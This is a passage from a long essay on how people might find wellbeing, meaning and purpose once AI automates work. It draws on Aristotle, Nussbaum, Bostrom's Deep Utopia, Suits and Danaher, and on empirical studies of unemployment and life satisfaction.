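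*Legal responses to the AI-driven work automation* reports that the research began in 2020 with a plan to test a more mixed hypothesis, that automation weakens the virtues but makes contemplation easier. Aristotle gives some grounds for the worry about the virtues, since generous people need money to give away and brave people need dangers to face. He also says that the gods would look absurd making contracts and returning deposits. Marta could be patient with her nephew in any society, but a city without want or danger would give her few chances to be brave. An Aristotelian who ranks contemplation highest can accept this as a step closer to the gods, but one who considers the practical virtues central to a good life has to find new occasions for them.

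Ober and Tasioulas also value jobs because through work people struggle with a physical reality they did not make, and come to understand it. But a sculptor struggles with stone whether or not anyone pays her, so their argument is a reason to want difficult activities rather than employment.

Mardosas (2024), in *Meaningful Work, Post-Work, and Contemporary Aristotelianism*, develops that idea using the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's concept of a *practice*, a cooperative activity that has its own standards of excellence and extends the powers of the people who take part. Farming, medicine, music and football all count. A doctor who treats patients only for the money misses the goods that medicine itself offers. On this account, flourishing depends on whether people take part in practices, not on whether they have jobs, and Mardosas concludes that people should demand both better work and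 less of it.

Some Aristotelians would still keep a little work for everyone. Mardosas cites Andrea Veltman, who thinks there is only a slim possibility of living well without meaningful work, but that a few hours a day might be enough. He also uses Matthew Sinnicks's distinction between practices that serve a community's needs, such as care work, and practices that aim at excellence, such as the arts, sciences and sports. The first kind can be tedious, and machines could take over much of the tedious work, leaving people more time for the rest. It is less certain whether people would pursue medicine to a high standard if machines already cured every patient.

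### A day and the institutions behind it

Marta spends the morning at a district meeting about whether to turn an empty warehouse into a theatre. Machines have estimated what the plans would cost, but the residents have to decide what they want. In the afternoon she joins a group reading medieval recipes for medicines and uses her training to judge which ones might have worked. Her cello teacher, a machine that no longer flatters her, tells her that her intonation is poor and shows her how to improve it. By evening she is tired, so she plays cards.

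Marta's day depends on more than a free flat. In IWM's *Ancient Help for Modern Problems the Case of Aristotle*, the philosopher Carlos Fraenkel proposes an unconditional income for everyone, with schools, colleges, libraries, museums and theatres as public goods. Marta also needs meetings with real decisions to make, and teachers whose makers care whether she learns. Her nephew's school would have to prepare him for free time, much as Aristotle wanted children to study some subjects purely for the sake of leisure.

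Fraenkel points out that the goods of the mind don't run out, however many people read *Anna Karenina*. He expects people devoted to these goods to want only moderate wealth, since earning more would take time away from what they enjoy. His expectation is a little optimistic, because admiration is still scarce, and poets compete for it as hard as other people compete for bigger houses.

Habits of mind may be a larger obstacle than money. *Leisure* argues that people stay attached to work because they believe it makes them happier and better, and that they tend to prefer hobbies with useful results, such as gardening and woodworking. If so, many residents of Marta's city would feel guilty about spending time in the reading group, at least for a generation.

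### Capabilities and the freedom not to use them

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum offers a less demanding version of the theory. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she lists ten things that everyone should be able to do or be. They include living a life of normal length, being healthy, using the imagination, forming attachments, planning one's own life, playing, and taking part in politics. She argues that a just government brings every citizen up to a threshold in each, and that a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

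Nussbaum distinguishes a capability from its use. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten more. She thinks governments should make sure that people can eat, vote and study, then let them choose whether to. She makes an exception for children, who have to go to school because they can't develop the capabilities otherwise.

Her list also includes the right to seek employment on equal terms with others, which would mean little if no employer needed workers. A post-work version of the list would have to protect what employment used to provide, such as a part in shared projects.

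Nussbaum presents her list of capabilities as a basis for politics that people of different religions and philosophies could share, not as a full theory of how to live. This makes it less useful to anyone hoping to avoid a city where people spend their lives on screens. If every resident can use the library and nobody ever does, the government has met Nussbaum's standard, but Aristotle would still consider the city a failure.

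### Lives that test the theory

Crisp's joyless novelist, who has every virtue and achievement but enjoys none of it, seems to be a problem for eudaemonists. Aristotle would say that the description is inconsistent, because someone who takes no pleasure in acting well isn't yet fully good, and healthy activity brings pleasure unless something impedes it. But depression can stop a mathematician from enjoying her proofs at all without making the proofs any worse. A eudaemonist should probably admit that such a life lacks something important, and can do so without becoming a hedonist, because Aristotle already treats pleasure as part of a complete activity. Admitting this does rule out a strict form of eudaemonism on which only exercising one's capacities makes a life good.

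The opposite case is harder. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and lawns. Rawls accepted that counting grass is the good for this man if by nature he enjoys nothing else. A eudaemonist has to say that he is missing out. She may suspect that he has never found a good teacher, but if he has tried friendship and mathematics and still prefers counting grass, she cannot point to any loss that he himself would recognise.

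Huxley's Epsilons show why someone might accept that result. A eudaemonist, unlike a hedonist, can say that oxygen starvation harmed them however much they enjoyed their lives, because it destroyed normal human capacities. By the same standard, however, a person born with a severe intellectual disability seems to have a bad life even if they are happy. The eudaemonist could instead judge each person by the capacities they actually have. She could then say that the disabled person's life is good, but she would also have to say that an Epsilon who makes full use of his stunted mind is flourishing.

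This difficulty becomes severe for a being whose nature can be edited at will. Suppose flourishing were the share of a person's capacities that she exercises well. A woman who exercises six of her ten capacities well scores 60%. If an engineer deletes the four she neglects, she scores 100%, and nobody would call that an improvement. Measuring her by her original human nature avoids this result but gives her no credit for new senses or talents. Counting her capacities instead would reward her for adding trivial ones, such as counting grass very fast. To say which capacities are worth having, a eudaemonist needs a standard that human nature doesn't supply.

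Ober and Tasioulas appeal to people's specific biological form, which fits them for life in the natural world. That is a reasonable guide for people as they are, but not for deciding whether to keep that form. Aristotle offers a partial answer when he says that nobody would choose to have every good thing if it meant becoming somebody else. On his view, an edit that replaced Marta with a contented stranger would do her no good. But his answer doesn't help with gradual edits, or with a child whose parents chose her nature before she was born.

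Aristotle also appealed to a standard beyond human nature. Fraenkel explains that he ranked the life of the mind highest partly because it makes people more like God, a pure intelligence behind the order of the universe. Fraenkel concedes that without that belief, the argument from human nature won't refute someone who admits he is able to learn physics but still prefers showing off his new Porsche. A eudaemonist could instead claim that knowledge and friendship are good on reflection, whatever anyone's nature. She would then hold an objective-list theory, and could no longer use human nature to explain why those items are on the list.

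### Slaves and philosophers

Aristotle's citizens had leisure because slaves and women did the work. Mardosas describes how farmers, craftsmen and traders would support Aristotle's ideal city without being citizens, because he believed that manual work damages the mind. The period he lived in doesn't excuse this view, since democratic Athens admired its artisans. The obvious reply is that machines can now do what slaves did, so everyone can have leisure. This reply works as long as the machines can't suffer.

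A second kind of elitism remains, because Aristotle ranks philosophy above everything else that people do. *Leisure* finds some inequality in nearly every account that treats leisure as more than avoiding work. MacIntyre's practices include football and farming, which reduces the problem, but a eudaemonist must still rank a life of practices above a life of television. Hedonists rank lives too, but by a standard that doesn't favour the educated.

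Ranking lives can easily lead to interfering in them. Aristotle, in *Politics*, wanted lawmakers to mould citizens to suit their form of government, an aim that Mustapha Mond, the World Controller in *Brave New World*, could have shared. To avoid such interference, Nussbaum proposes guaranteeing people the capabilities they need to flourish and letting adults choose whether to use them. One can also hold that a man who spends his life counting blades of grass has a poor life while denying that anyone may stop him.

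A government might still misuse the theory. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) warns that people may lose capacities by relying on AI, but acknowledges that institutions could cite its argument to deny useful automation to disabled people and overburdened workers. Someone who needs a machine to read her letters aloud gives up one activity and gains many others, so a eudaemonist who considered only the lost effort would misjudge her case.

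### What Epicurus would advise

Epicurus, who founded his school in Athens some fifteen years after Aristotle's death, held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. He lived mostly on bread and water and spent his days discussing philosophy with friends. Aristotle would have approved of most of this way of life, but not of Epicurus's advice to stay out of politics. *Εudaimonia, Pleasure and the Defeat of Particularity* (2020) calls ancient hedonism an unintended form of escapism.

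Rawls offered a reason why the two kinds of advice overlap. His Aristotelian Principle holds that people generally enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as the ability grows and the activity becomes more complex. By this principle, people who can play both chess and draughts tend to prefer chess. Hedonists can accept the principle because Rawls presented it as a tendency in human psychology.

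Suppose Marta's weekly film gives her 40 units of pleasure at first but loses a tenth of its appeal each week, while an evening of cello practice starts at 20 units and gains one each week as she improves. The cello gives her more pleasure than the film from the sixth week, and its total overtakes the film's in the eleventh. A eudaemonist and a thoughtful hedonist would both tell her to practise.

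They agree because people tire of films and improve at skills, and engineers might change both. If a machine could make every film as absorbing as the first, or a drug could stop Marta from getting used to them, films would give her more pleasure each week than the cello until the twenty-first week, and the cello's total would not catch up until the forty-first. If the drug also doubled her enjoyment of films, the hedonist would advise her to sell the cello unless she expected to keep improving for years.

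## Purpose and achievement when machines do everything better

A eudaemonist would tell Marta to keep practising the cello, but the purpose of practising would be less clear if a machine could give her the skill overnight. Most of Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is about people in that position, who could get almost anything more easily by asking a machine than by working for it.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

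Bostrom calls the loss of jobs *shallow redundancy* and the loss of any practical reason to make an effort *deep redundancy*. He considers shallow redundancy a relatively superficial problem. A society could solve it with a leisure culture that helps people enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation and develop their talents without an employer. Cuthbertson reports in *AI and the meaning of life* that this would mean overhauling the school curriculum to put enjoyment and appreciation ahead of usefulness.

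Deep redundancy, which comes with the post-instrumental condition, affects hobbies too. Marta would no longer need to swim for her heart or study Portuguese, because tiny robots could condition her body while she slept and a machine could edit the language into her brain. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis notes that on Bostrom's account, many activities people think they value for their own sake lose their appeal once they are no longer useful. So someone who says that without a job she would get fit, learn languages and see more of her children has answered only the problem of shallow redundancy.

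Bostrom thinks even parents could become redundant. If a machine could bring up a child better than any person, he writes, parents would be "slightly harming" the child whenever they did some "DIY parenting". This assumes the child gains nothing from having her own parents in particular. A girl who would rather hear her father stumble through a bedtime story than hear a machine read it perfectly still needs him.

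In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. People have always had to meet demands such as paying rent and brushing their teeth, and nobody knows what would happen to a human personality without them.

The philosopher Matthew Hammerton, reviewing Bostrom's book in 2024, expects many readers to wonder why they should care about such a remote problem. Bostrom answers that people may soon have to choose what kind of future they want, and that extreme cases help to separate values that usually occur together, much as a particle accelerator breaks matter into its parts. Marta's swim normally gives her pleasure, exercise, a healthier heart and a sense of progress all at once, so it's hard to tell which of these she would miss.

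### Bostrom's five answers

Bostrom offers what he calls five rings of defence against futility, the innermost of which is pleasure. He told Clearer Thinking that pleasure might be the most important thing, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they sampled what a mature technology could provide. But a person who tries heroin might also change her mind about it, so a change of mind after sampling would not show that the earlier view was wrong.

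He then adds "experience texture", meaning that the pleasure comes with something worth attending to, such as a beautiful landscape or a scientific truth. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that engineers could give people the critical judgement of a great literary scholar, or make them into beings who enjoyed art as far above Shakespeare as Shakespeare is above a tree frog.

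Over a billion years, people might run out of art worth their attention. Engineers could abolish the feeling of boredom, but Bostrom doubts they could abolish boringness, which he treats as a feature of a life itself. His example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who edits his own mind so that he delights in carving one table leg after another. Most readers find Peer's life boring, even though he is never bored. A hedonist would say these readers are imagining how they would feel in his place, which is irrelevant to how well his life is going for him.

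Activities worth doing for their own sake are a partial answer, because some of them don't depend on novelty. Bostrom suggests that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. Alexander pictures an English aristocrat who reads the paper, walks the dog, plays snooker and reads Jane Austen in the evening. Nobody accuses him of wireheading, though few people would call his life a great one.

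People who want effort and a chance of failure can have *artificial purpose*, a goal they adopt to have something to pursue. The goal must include limits on how they may reach it. For example, a golfer aims to get the ball into eighteen holes with a club. Without that limit, she could carry it round by hand. Climbers could already hire a helicopter to reach a high summit, but they still climb. Machines that could teleport them there would add another shortcut they could refuse.

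Artificial purposes don't satisfy people who want somebody to need what they do. Bostrom suggests that these people could find purpose in their ties to other people and to traditions.

### Climbing Everest for a friend

Alexander recounts a case in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. Suppose Marta's neighbour Tomas has 50 units of pleasure a week. He has a machine adjust his brain so that he will drop permanently to 30 unless Marta climbs the mountain on foot. Marta climbs it because she is fond of him.

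Tomas's misery would have been real, and Marta prevented it. But her climb leaves him with only the 50 units he had before he altered his brain, so she is like a firefighter putting out a fire that a friend lit to give her something to do. Tomas could instead arrange to rise to 60 if she succeeds. But a machine could have given him the extra 10 units directly, so a hedonist would see no gain in the climb itself unless Marta enjoyed it.

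Marta could also try a shortcut, by asking a machine either to reverse the adjustment or to convince Tomas that she was on the summit while she stayed at home. Bostrom's own version of the case rules out both, because Marta wants Tomas's wishes to come true and he wishes her to climb Everest herself. Reversing the adjustment would erase his wish without fulfilling it, and tricking him would leave it unfulfilled however pleased he felt. A desire theorist can therefore say that Marta has to climb Everest to get what she wants.

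Bostrom concludes that Marta now has "a real purpose", though he concedes the case is a bit hokey, and Alexander finds it gimmicky. It seems contrived because Tomas acquired the wish only to give Marta something to fulfil. Her purpose is real in the sense that no machine can do the climb for her, but the arrangement makes sense only if having a purpose is already good for her. The case won't satisfy anyone who thinks purposes matter because they meet needs that would have existed anyway.

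More ordinary cases avoid this difficulty because nobody invented the wishes involved to keep someone else busy. A bride who asks her oldest friend for a speech may be disappointed if a machine writes it, even if the speech is better. A community that wants to keep up a religious fast can't have robots fast for it. If Marta's grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, only they can fulfil that hope. Bostrom expects such reasons to become more noticeable as urgent ones disappear.

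They depend on people continuing to want things from one another. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, has a friend who would rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but she told him that not all of her friends feel the same. If AI companions became more charming than people, people might no longer especially want Marta's speeches.

Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that the beings who live in such a future would share Bostrom's values. He finds the book's suggestions suited to academics in rich Western countries, and points out that people in other times cared more about honour, conquest and having many descendants. Davis similarly objects that anyone able to redesign her own mind would soon stop being recognisably human. Both are probably right about the very distant future, but the first people to reach a post-instrumental condition would have to rely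 on their existing values to decide which of their wants to keep.

### Suits and the grasshopper's utopia

Golf and mountaineering are games by the definition that the philosopher Bernard Suits gave in *The Grasshopper* (1978). The book is a comic dialogue whose hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who has played all summer and would sooner starve than work. Ludwig Wittgenstein had used games as his example of things that share a name but no common feature, and a review in the New Statesman (2019) argues that Suits showed he had given up too quickly. In short, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Reiland, in *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, sets out the full definition, which has three parts:

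1. The player tries to bring about some state of affairs, the *prelusory goal*. In golf it is that the ball is in the hole, which one can describe without mentioning golf.
2. She uses only the means that the rules permit, and the rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. Suits calls these *constitutive rules*, because without them there would be no game.
3. She accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible. This is the *lusory attitude*.

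A passage reprinted in Broadview Press' *Philosophizing About Games* shows why the attitude matters. A man who wants to get from A to C for a concert can't understand why anybody would forbid him to go through B, since the ban only obstructs him. His companion wants to reach C before a rival and without going through B, so the ban is part of the fun for him.

Suits imagines a utopia in which machines grant every wish instantly, and argues that games would be the only serious occupation left. Striving for something means overcoming obstacles, but people in this utopia could remove any obstacle by wishing. Anyone who still faced one would be doing so unnecessarily and by choice. By Suits's definition she would be playing a game, even if she was building a house or proving a theorem. Devine and Lopez Frias (2020), in *Notes to Philosophy of Sport*, report that this "Utopian thesis" has many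 supporters and many detractors.

Suits's argument covers only striving to overcome obstacles. Having lunch with an old friend involves no obstacle, and neither does listening to Haydn. Suits thought that much art would disappear because it depends on human frustration, but people could presumably still enjoy existing works. His utopia is better described as a place where games replace work, while friendship and idle pleasures continue.

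Suits himself was uneasy about the result. Near the end of the book the Grasshopper has a vision of utopians who can't bear to think that they are only playing. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones and that solved scientific problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the machines.

### Danaher's case for withdrawal

John Danaher, a legal philosopher in Galway, thinks people should welcome a life of games. He proposed a larger role for games in Danaher (2017), *Building a Post-work Utopia*, which considers people who live much longer and have no jobs. He defends this view more fully in Danaher (2019), *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*.

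Danaher begins by arguing that paid work is bad as an institution, even though many people like their jobs. It subjects workers to the arbitrary power of employers, spreads its rewards unequally and takes over their free time, and technology makes all of this worse. Each person may be right to take a job even though everyone would be better off in a world without jobs. But Danaher sees a paradox in relying on automation to end work. Machines capable of ending drudgery would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which people might have hoped to pursue in their new free time.

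John Danaher once favoured merging people with machines so that people could keep up. He now considers this risky because the technology is uncertain, and thinks it might only draw people back into work. He instead recommends *withdrawal*, in which machines would pursue the important results while people devoted themselves to family, friends and games. In his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he calls this a virtual utopia, a term that covers ordinary games as well as computer-generated worlds.

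Danaher adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game must be trivial and its players must know it. He wants this to exclude religion and consumerism, since believers and shoppers don't regard what they do as trivial. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has described both as virtual-reality games. The condition also excludes pointless office jobs, because an employee who stops doing the work can lose her home. Danaher insists that the skills, friendships and disappointments within a game are still real.

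His best argument is that people in a world of games could pursue a craft and ignore the market. Chess masters and blacksmiths flourish by dedicating themselves to doing something well, but the need to make money often forces them to compromise. This argument is persuasive for chess, where a stronger opponent exposes a player's mistakes. It is less persuasive for furniture, because makers learn a lot from customers who complain that a chair wobbles, and they might learn less if nobody needed the chair.

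Danaher gives less weight to an argument that draws on Hannah Arendt's ranking of human activities. She put labour, the endless upkeep of the body, below making durable things, and put acting freely among other people above both. The argument is that games would leave more room for free action. Danaher also follows the philosopher Brian O'Connor in defending idleness, arguing that people who needn't please an employer can live by their own choices. These arguments favour different lives, since idleness involves none of the years of practice needed to master a craft.

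Danaher replies that people might have a duty to accept such lives even if they would be impoverished. If self-driving cars were much safer than human drivers, nobody would be entitled to endanger others by insisting on driving. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who operated less well than a machine should stop operating, however much meaning she found in surgery.

### Play and achievement

Danaher's argument depends on what is good about games, which Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas disagree about in *Games and the Good*. Hurka argues that the rules of a game make success difficult, and that doing something difficult is valuable in itself. He also thinks it is good that players choose the activity because it is difficult. Since the goal of a game is trivial, he locates all of its value in the process. Tasioulas argues that the main good of game-playing is play.

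Tasioulas returned to the question with Josiah Ober in *Work, Play, Reality*, which describes factory workers who kick a ball about in their lunch break. The workers get mostly fun from it and hardly any athletic achievement. This describes casual players well, but it is a poor description of a professional who has trained for the Olympics since she was six. Games seem to offer play to everyone, and achievement as well to those who take them seriously.

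Ober and Tasioulas also deny that difficulty is enough for achievement, which they think requires a worthwhile result. Suppose that Marta, when she was a hospital pharmacist, spent an hour tracing a dosing error that would have killed a patient, then spent the next evening on an equally difficult chess problem. Most people would not consider these equal achievements, as they would be if only difficulty counted. Ober and Tasioulas therefore think that, for most people, chess or golf could not replace the achievements of nursing, plumbing or teaching. They add that well-paid people in pointless jobs are often unfulfilled even when the tasks are hard.

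Ober and Tasioulas seem to be right that a life of games would lack something Marta's old job gave her. But the patient would lose nothing, because in a post-instrumental condition a machine would catch the error before Marta saw the prescription. The hospital could give her back her achievement only by letting some errors through. Ober and Tasioulas have good reasons to keep people at work while they are useful there, but their argument gives much less support to keeping them there when they endanger patients.

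Ober and Tasioulas also object to virtual worlds, because they value contact with a world that people did not make. The philosopher David Chalmers, by contrast, holds that life in a simulation can be as good as life outside one. Their objection does not apply to physical games such as football and mountaineering.

### Real challenge and predictable sport

Eliezer Yudkowsky treats challenge as central to *fun theory*, his name for the study of what would make a very good future enjoyable to live in. He starts from the familiar prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. Games take effort too, so people would want programs to help with the hard parts, and designers might as well make the games easier. If this continued, the player would end up staring for ever at a screen displaying "YOU WIN".

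He concludes that people need goals that are good to pursue, not just good to have reached. Some goals, such as curing cancer, matter only for their result. A researcher who has spent twenty years looking for a cure should buy one from an alien for thirty dollars if she can, because the patients matter more than her project. But curing cancer can't occupy a civilisation for ever, because eventually someone will succeed.

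Yudkowsky thinks an activity is worth pursuing over the long run only if the effort, the victory and the experience are all real. In a running race, the other runners should be real people, no hidden program should have decided who will win, and the runner should depend on her own legs and will. His main objection to a future of passive bliss is that he doesn't want to become a passive being. That gives him a reason to refuse such a future, but someone who would like to become passive could ignore it.

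His view is closer to Suits's than it first appears. The cancer example implies that people should accept a machine's help whenever the result matters enough. If machines can deliver every important result, the only challenges left will be those whose results matter little apart from the pursuit, and Suits would call most of them games.

Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. In weightlifting, success depends mainly on biology and training. If scientists understood both completely, a computer could predict from an athlete's genes exactly how much she would lift after two years of the perfect programme. The competitors would all have nearly ideal genes, and the gold medal might go to whoever skipped her mother's funeral to train. If athletes had artificial bodies, the richest might buy the best one, and the contest would mostly become an argument over which bodies the rules allowed.

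He admits that team sports would be harder to predict, and imagines a forecast that gives a baseball team a 78.6% chance of winning. Spectators already accept similar forecasts in chess, where a player rated 225 points above her opponent can expect to score about 0.79 of a point per game. Exact predictions for individuals would do more damage. Organisers could assign bodies by lottery or keep the forecasts secret, but if a test at birth had already told a lifter whether she had a hidden talent, they could do little for her wish to find out for herself.

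People might still enjoy getting better at things. Marta doesn't practise the cello to find out whether she will become the best cellist in the world, and a correct forecast that she will play a Bach suite well in three years might even encourage her. Alexander's objection is strongest for people who care about winning or about surprise.

### Does a meaningful life have to produce anything?

Philosophers who write about meaning in life usually distinguish it from happiness. Nelson Mandela's years in prison were miserable, but hardly anyone thinks they made his life meaningless. *Subjectivists* hold that meaning depends on the person's own attitudes. Richard Taylor (1970) imagined that the gods condemned Sisyphus to push a stone uphill for ever but mercifully gave him a craving to push stones, and suggested that this would give his life meaning. *Objectivists* hold that some pursuits are worthwhile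 and others aren't, whatever anyone feels about them. Susan Wolf combines the two views and says a life is meaningful when a person loves things that are worth loving.

For a subjectivist, deep redundancy is a technical problem. If Marta feels that her life is pointless, an engineer can give her a passion for stones, or one for table legs, like Peer's. An objectivist will say that this changes only how her life feels, not whether it has a point.

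Thaddeus Metz, a prominent objectivist, argues that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom accepts that people in deep utopia would fail this condition, because machines would produce all the value without them. If a person would do v_h units of good by performing a task, and a machine would otherwise do v_m units, the person makes a difference of v_h − v_m. In a post-instrumental condition, v_h is never larger than v_m, so the difference is zero or negative. It would be negative for parents who do some "DIY parenting".

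This calculation makes the condition very demanding even today. If Marta had never become a pharmacist, the hospital would have hired someone else, perhaps someone nearly as good, so by this measure her twenty years there achieved very little. Most people would say that she still helped her patients, because she was the one who checked their medicines. But if doing good oneself is enough, even when someone else would have done it, people in deep utopia could also produce value by doing things by hand, as long as they chose tasks where being slower or clumsier than a machine hurt nobody, such as cooking a friend's dinner. Metz's condition therefore rules out less than Bostrom concedes, unless producing value requires making the world better than it would otherwise have been.

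Bostrom himself replies that people could be oriented towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and he asks why that shouldn't be enough. They would have more opportunity for this in utopia, with more good to appreciate and fewer distractions. A comparison with friendship supports him. A woman whose friend never falls ill is no worse a friend for never having nursed her, provided that she would have. But this shows only that she is a good friend. An objectivist like Metz could agree that people in utopia have admirable characters and still deny that their lives amount to much.

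Bostrom then develops a theory of "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Roughly, a life has meaning if it is devoted to a purpose that takes up much of it and reaches beyond everyday concerns. A monk who spends his days in prayer could meet this standard without producing anything useful, and so could people in deep utopia. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but objects that Bostrom never defends it systematically against its competitors, so an objectivist who insists on results has little reason to adopt it.

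Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and values are tied to work, which has traditionally been a means of self-realisation. The claim seems too strong if "work" means paid employment, because it would imply that people who bring up children or compose music without pay lack meaning. If "work" means any effort that achieves something, Bostrom has not overlooked it, since deep redundancy is the loss of that kind of effort.

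### Trading meaning for pleasure

Bostrom suggests that even if life in deep utopia contained less meaning, it might contain enough pleasure and beauty to make up for it. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a given loss of meaning, which we would need to know to decide whether utopia is worth having.

Whether life in deep utopia is better than a present-day life can depend on how much meaning is worth relative to pleasure, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a present-day life has 40 units of pleasure and 40 of meaning, and a utopian life has 100 of pleasure and 10 of meaning. If each unit of meaning is worth w units of pleasure, the present-day life is worth 40 + 40w and the utopian one 100 + 10w. The utopian life is better if w is below 2 and worse if it is above. A hedonist sets w at zero and so prefers the utopian life.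 Someone who thinks a life without achievement is hardly worth living may set it at 5. Bostrom can reply that getting rid of disease and misery might be reason enough to want utopia. If the present-day life also contains 30 units of suffering, the threshold rises from 2 to 3. The book doesn't establish which value of w is correct.

People who disagree about it might live differently. Alexander's favourite idea in *Deep Utopia*, which Bostrom mentions only in passing, is that there could be zones where utopia is suspended and the machines will not help. A climber who fell there could die. Alexander extends the idea to farming villages where people go hungry if the corn fails, and asks whether the machines should ignore a climber who shouts from a crevasse that she has changed her mind. Always rescuing her would remove the danger she had gone there to find, but if the machines never came, the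 law would be letting people die because of a decision they had made when they were safe and comfortable.

A neighbour's help would matter in such a village. But the residents would face hunger only because they had sent the machines away, so the same complaint would apply to their purposes as to Marta's climb for Tomas. Children born there would be in a different position, because they never chose to depend on the harvest.

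## What is known about people who live without paid work

Millions of people already live without paid work, including people who lost their jobs, retired, or depend on a spouse. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on these groups, and on people who could afford to stop working but mostly don't, to see what it implies for a heavily automated economy. They work at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build the AI that such an economy would use. They conclude that people can live well without jobs, but that an income alone is unlikely to be enough.

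### Three measures and the theories behind them

Each of the three survey measures of wellbeing fits one theory of the good life better than the others. A hedonist should care most about affective wellbeing, because adding up how people felt during each part of a day comes close to Bentham's sum of pleasures and pains.

Evaluative wellbeing, usually measured by a rating of life satisfaction from 0 to 10, seems closer to desire theory, because people answer by comparing their lives with what they hoped for. The match is imperfect, since people can be wrong about whether they have what they want, as Marta was about her cello playing.

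Eudaimonic wellbeing is the nearest thing to a test of eudaemonism, although Rawls's counter of grass might report a strong sense of purpose.

Among the unemployed, at least two of the three measures don't always rise and fall together, so we may have to choose between the theories to judge life without work.

### Dissatisfied people having good days

For *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (2009), Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues interviewed 366 full-time workers and 348 long-term unemployed people in and around Berlin and Magdeburg in 2008. Each person divided the previous day into episodes, described what they did in each, and rated four pleasant and four unpleasant feelings from 0 to 10. The score for the day is Σ h_j A_j, where h_j is the share of waking time spent on activity j and A_j is the average pleasant rating minus the average unpleasant rating during that activity.

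The workers rated their satisfaction with life much higher than the unemployed did, at 7.1 compared with 4.6. But the average scores for the day were almost the same, at 4.23 for the workers and 4.24 for the unemployed.

Unemployment had two effects on how much people enjoyed their day, and they cancelled out. The unemployed enjoyed almost every activity less than workers did. For example, they rated meals at 5.00 and television at 4.39, while workers rated them at 6.17 and 5.27. Knabe and colleagues call this the *saddening effect*, and estimate that it would lower a worker's score by 0.45 if nothing else changed. But workers spent an average of nearly six hours a day at work, which they rated at 2.72, lower than anything else they did. The unemployed spent that time on friends, television, housework and sleep, and this *time-composition effect* raised their score by 0.46. On Sundays, when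 most workers were free too, workers scored 5.58 and the unemployed 4.68.

Only 15% of the unemployed people the study's interviewers approached took part, and the most miserable may have been the most likely to refuse. A single survey also can't show that losing a job caused the gap in satisfaction. The unemployed had an average household income of €888 a month, compared with €2,974 for the workers, and adjusting for income, health, education and other differences cut the gap from 2.5 points to about 1.2.

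The main result reappears elsewhere. In *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being*, Hoang and Knabe (2021) used a nationally representative British survey from 2014 and 2015. They found no clear sign of a saddening effect, which left the unemployed with only the advantage of not being at work. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Hoang and Knabe report that the unemployed enjoyed their days slightly more than the employed did on average. They also stress that hardly anything harms life satisfaction as much as losing a job.

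### What a hedonist and a eudaemonist make of it

A hedonist counts how people feel during the day rather than how they judge their lives as a whole. People make that overall judgement when an interviewer asks for it, but they spend most of the day thinking about other things. If the thought of being jobless upsets them at some point, their ratings of how they felt at that moment already include it. On this reading, long-term unemployment is much less bad for people than their judgements of their lives suggest.

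A hedonist could also expect people in a post-work society to feel better than unemployed people do now. The unemployed rated looking for a job at 0.83, the worst rating for any activity in either group, and nobody in Marta's city would have to do it. The hedonist might even expect every day to match the workers' Sunday score of 5.58. That would be too optimistic if workers enjoy Sunday partly because it is a break from work.

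However, the German figures are slightly less favourable to the unemployed than they look, because they are averages over waking time and the unemployed were awake for nearly an hour less each day. Multiplying each score by the hours awake gives about 69 for the workers and 66 for the unemployed. By Bentham's sum, the workers' day was about 5% better, if sleep counts for nothing and zero on the scale means neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

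A eudaemonist would conclude from the equal moods that mood is a poor measure of how well someone is living. The unemployed watched an hour more television a day than the workers, and fewer of them volunteered. Their low satisfaction would seem to a eudaemonist to be a correct judgement that their lives lack something.

But satisfaction doesn't follow activity very closely either. Chan and colleagues describe a German study of unemployed people who became pensioners when they reached retirement age. Their incomes and routines barely changed, yet they became significantly more satisfied with their lives. In a wider European study, depression fell by 23% when people passed the age of early retirement. People whose routines stay the same are not exercising their capacities any better, so the most likely explanation is that nobody expects them to have a job any more. A eudaemonist could reply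 that a respected place in society is part of flourishing, but a society could give people that respect without requiring them to work.

Desire theory fits the satisfaction scores most easily. Economists count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so everyone in the group has an important unfulfilled desire. The unemployed are therefore a poor guide to how people would fare if they didn't want jobs.

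### Deaths after plant closures

Losing a job is dangerous, which makes the good days of the unemployed less reassuring. In *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, Browning and Heinesen (2011) compared 33,070 Danish men whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002 with a much larger group of men whose workplaces stayed open, weighted to match them in age, education, earnings, past illness and much else. Healthy and sick employees alike lose their jobs when a workplace closes, so poor health is less likely to have caused the job loss. The study covered only men who had held steady full-time jobs, so the results may not apply to women or casual workers.

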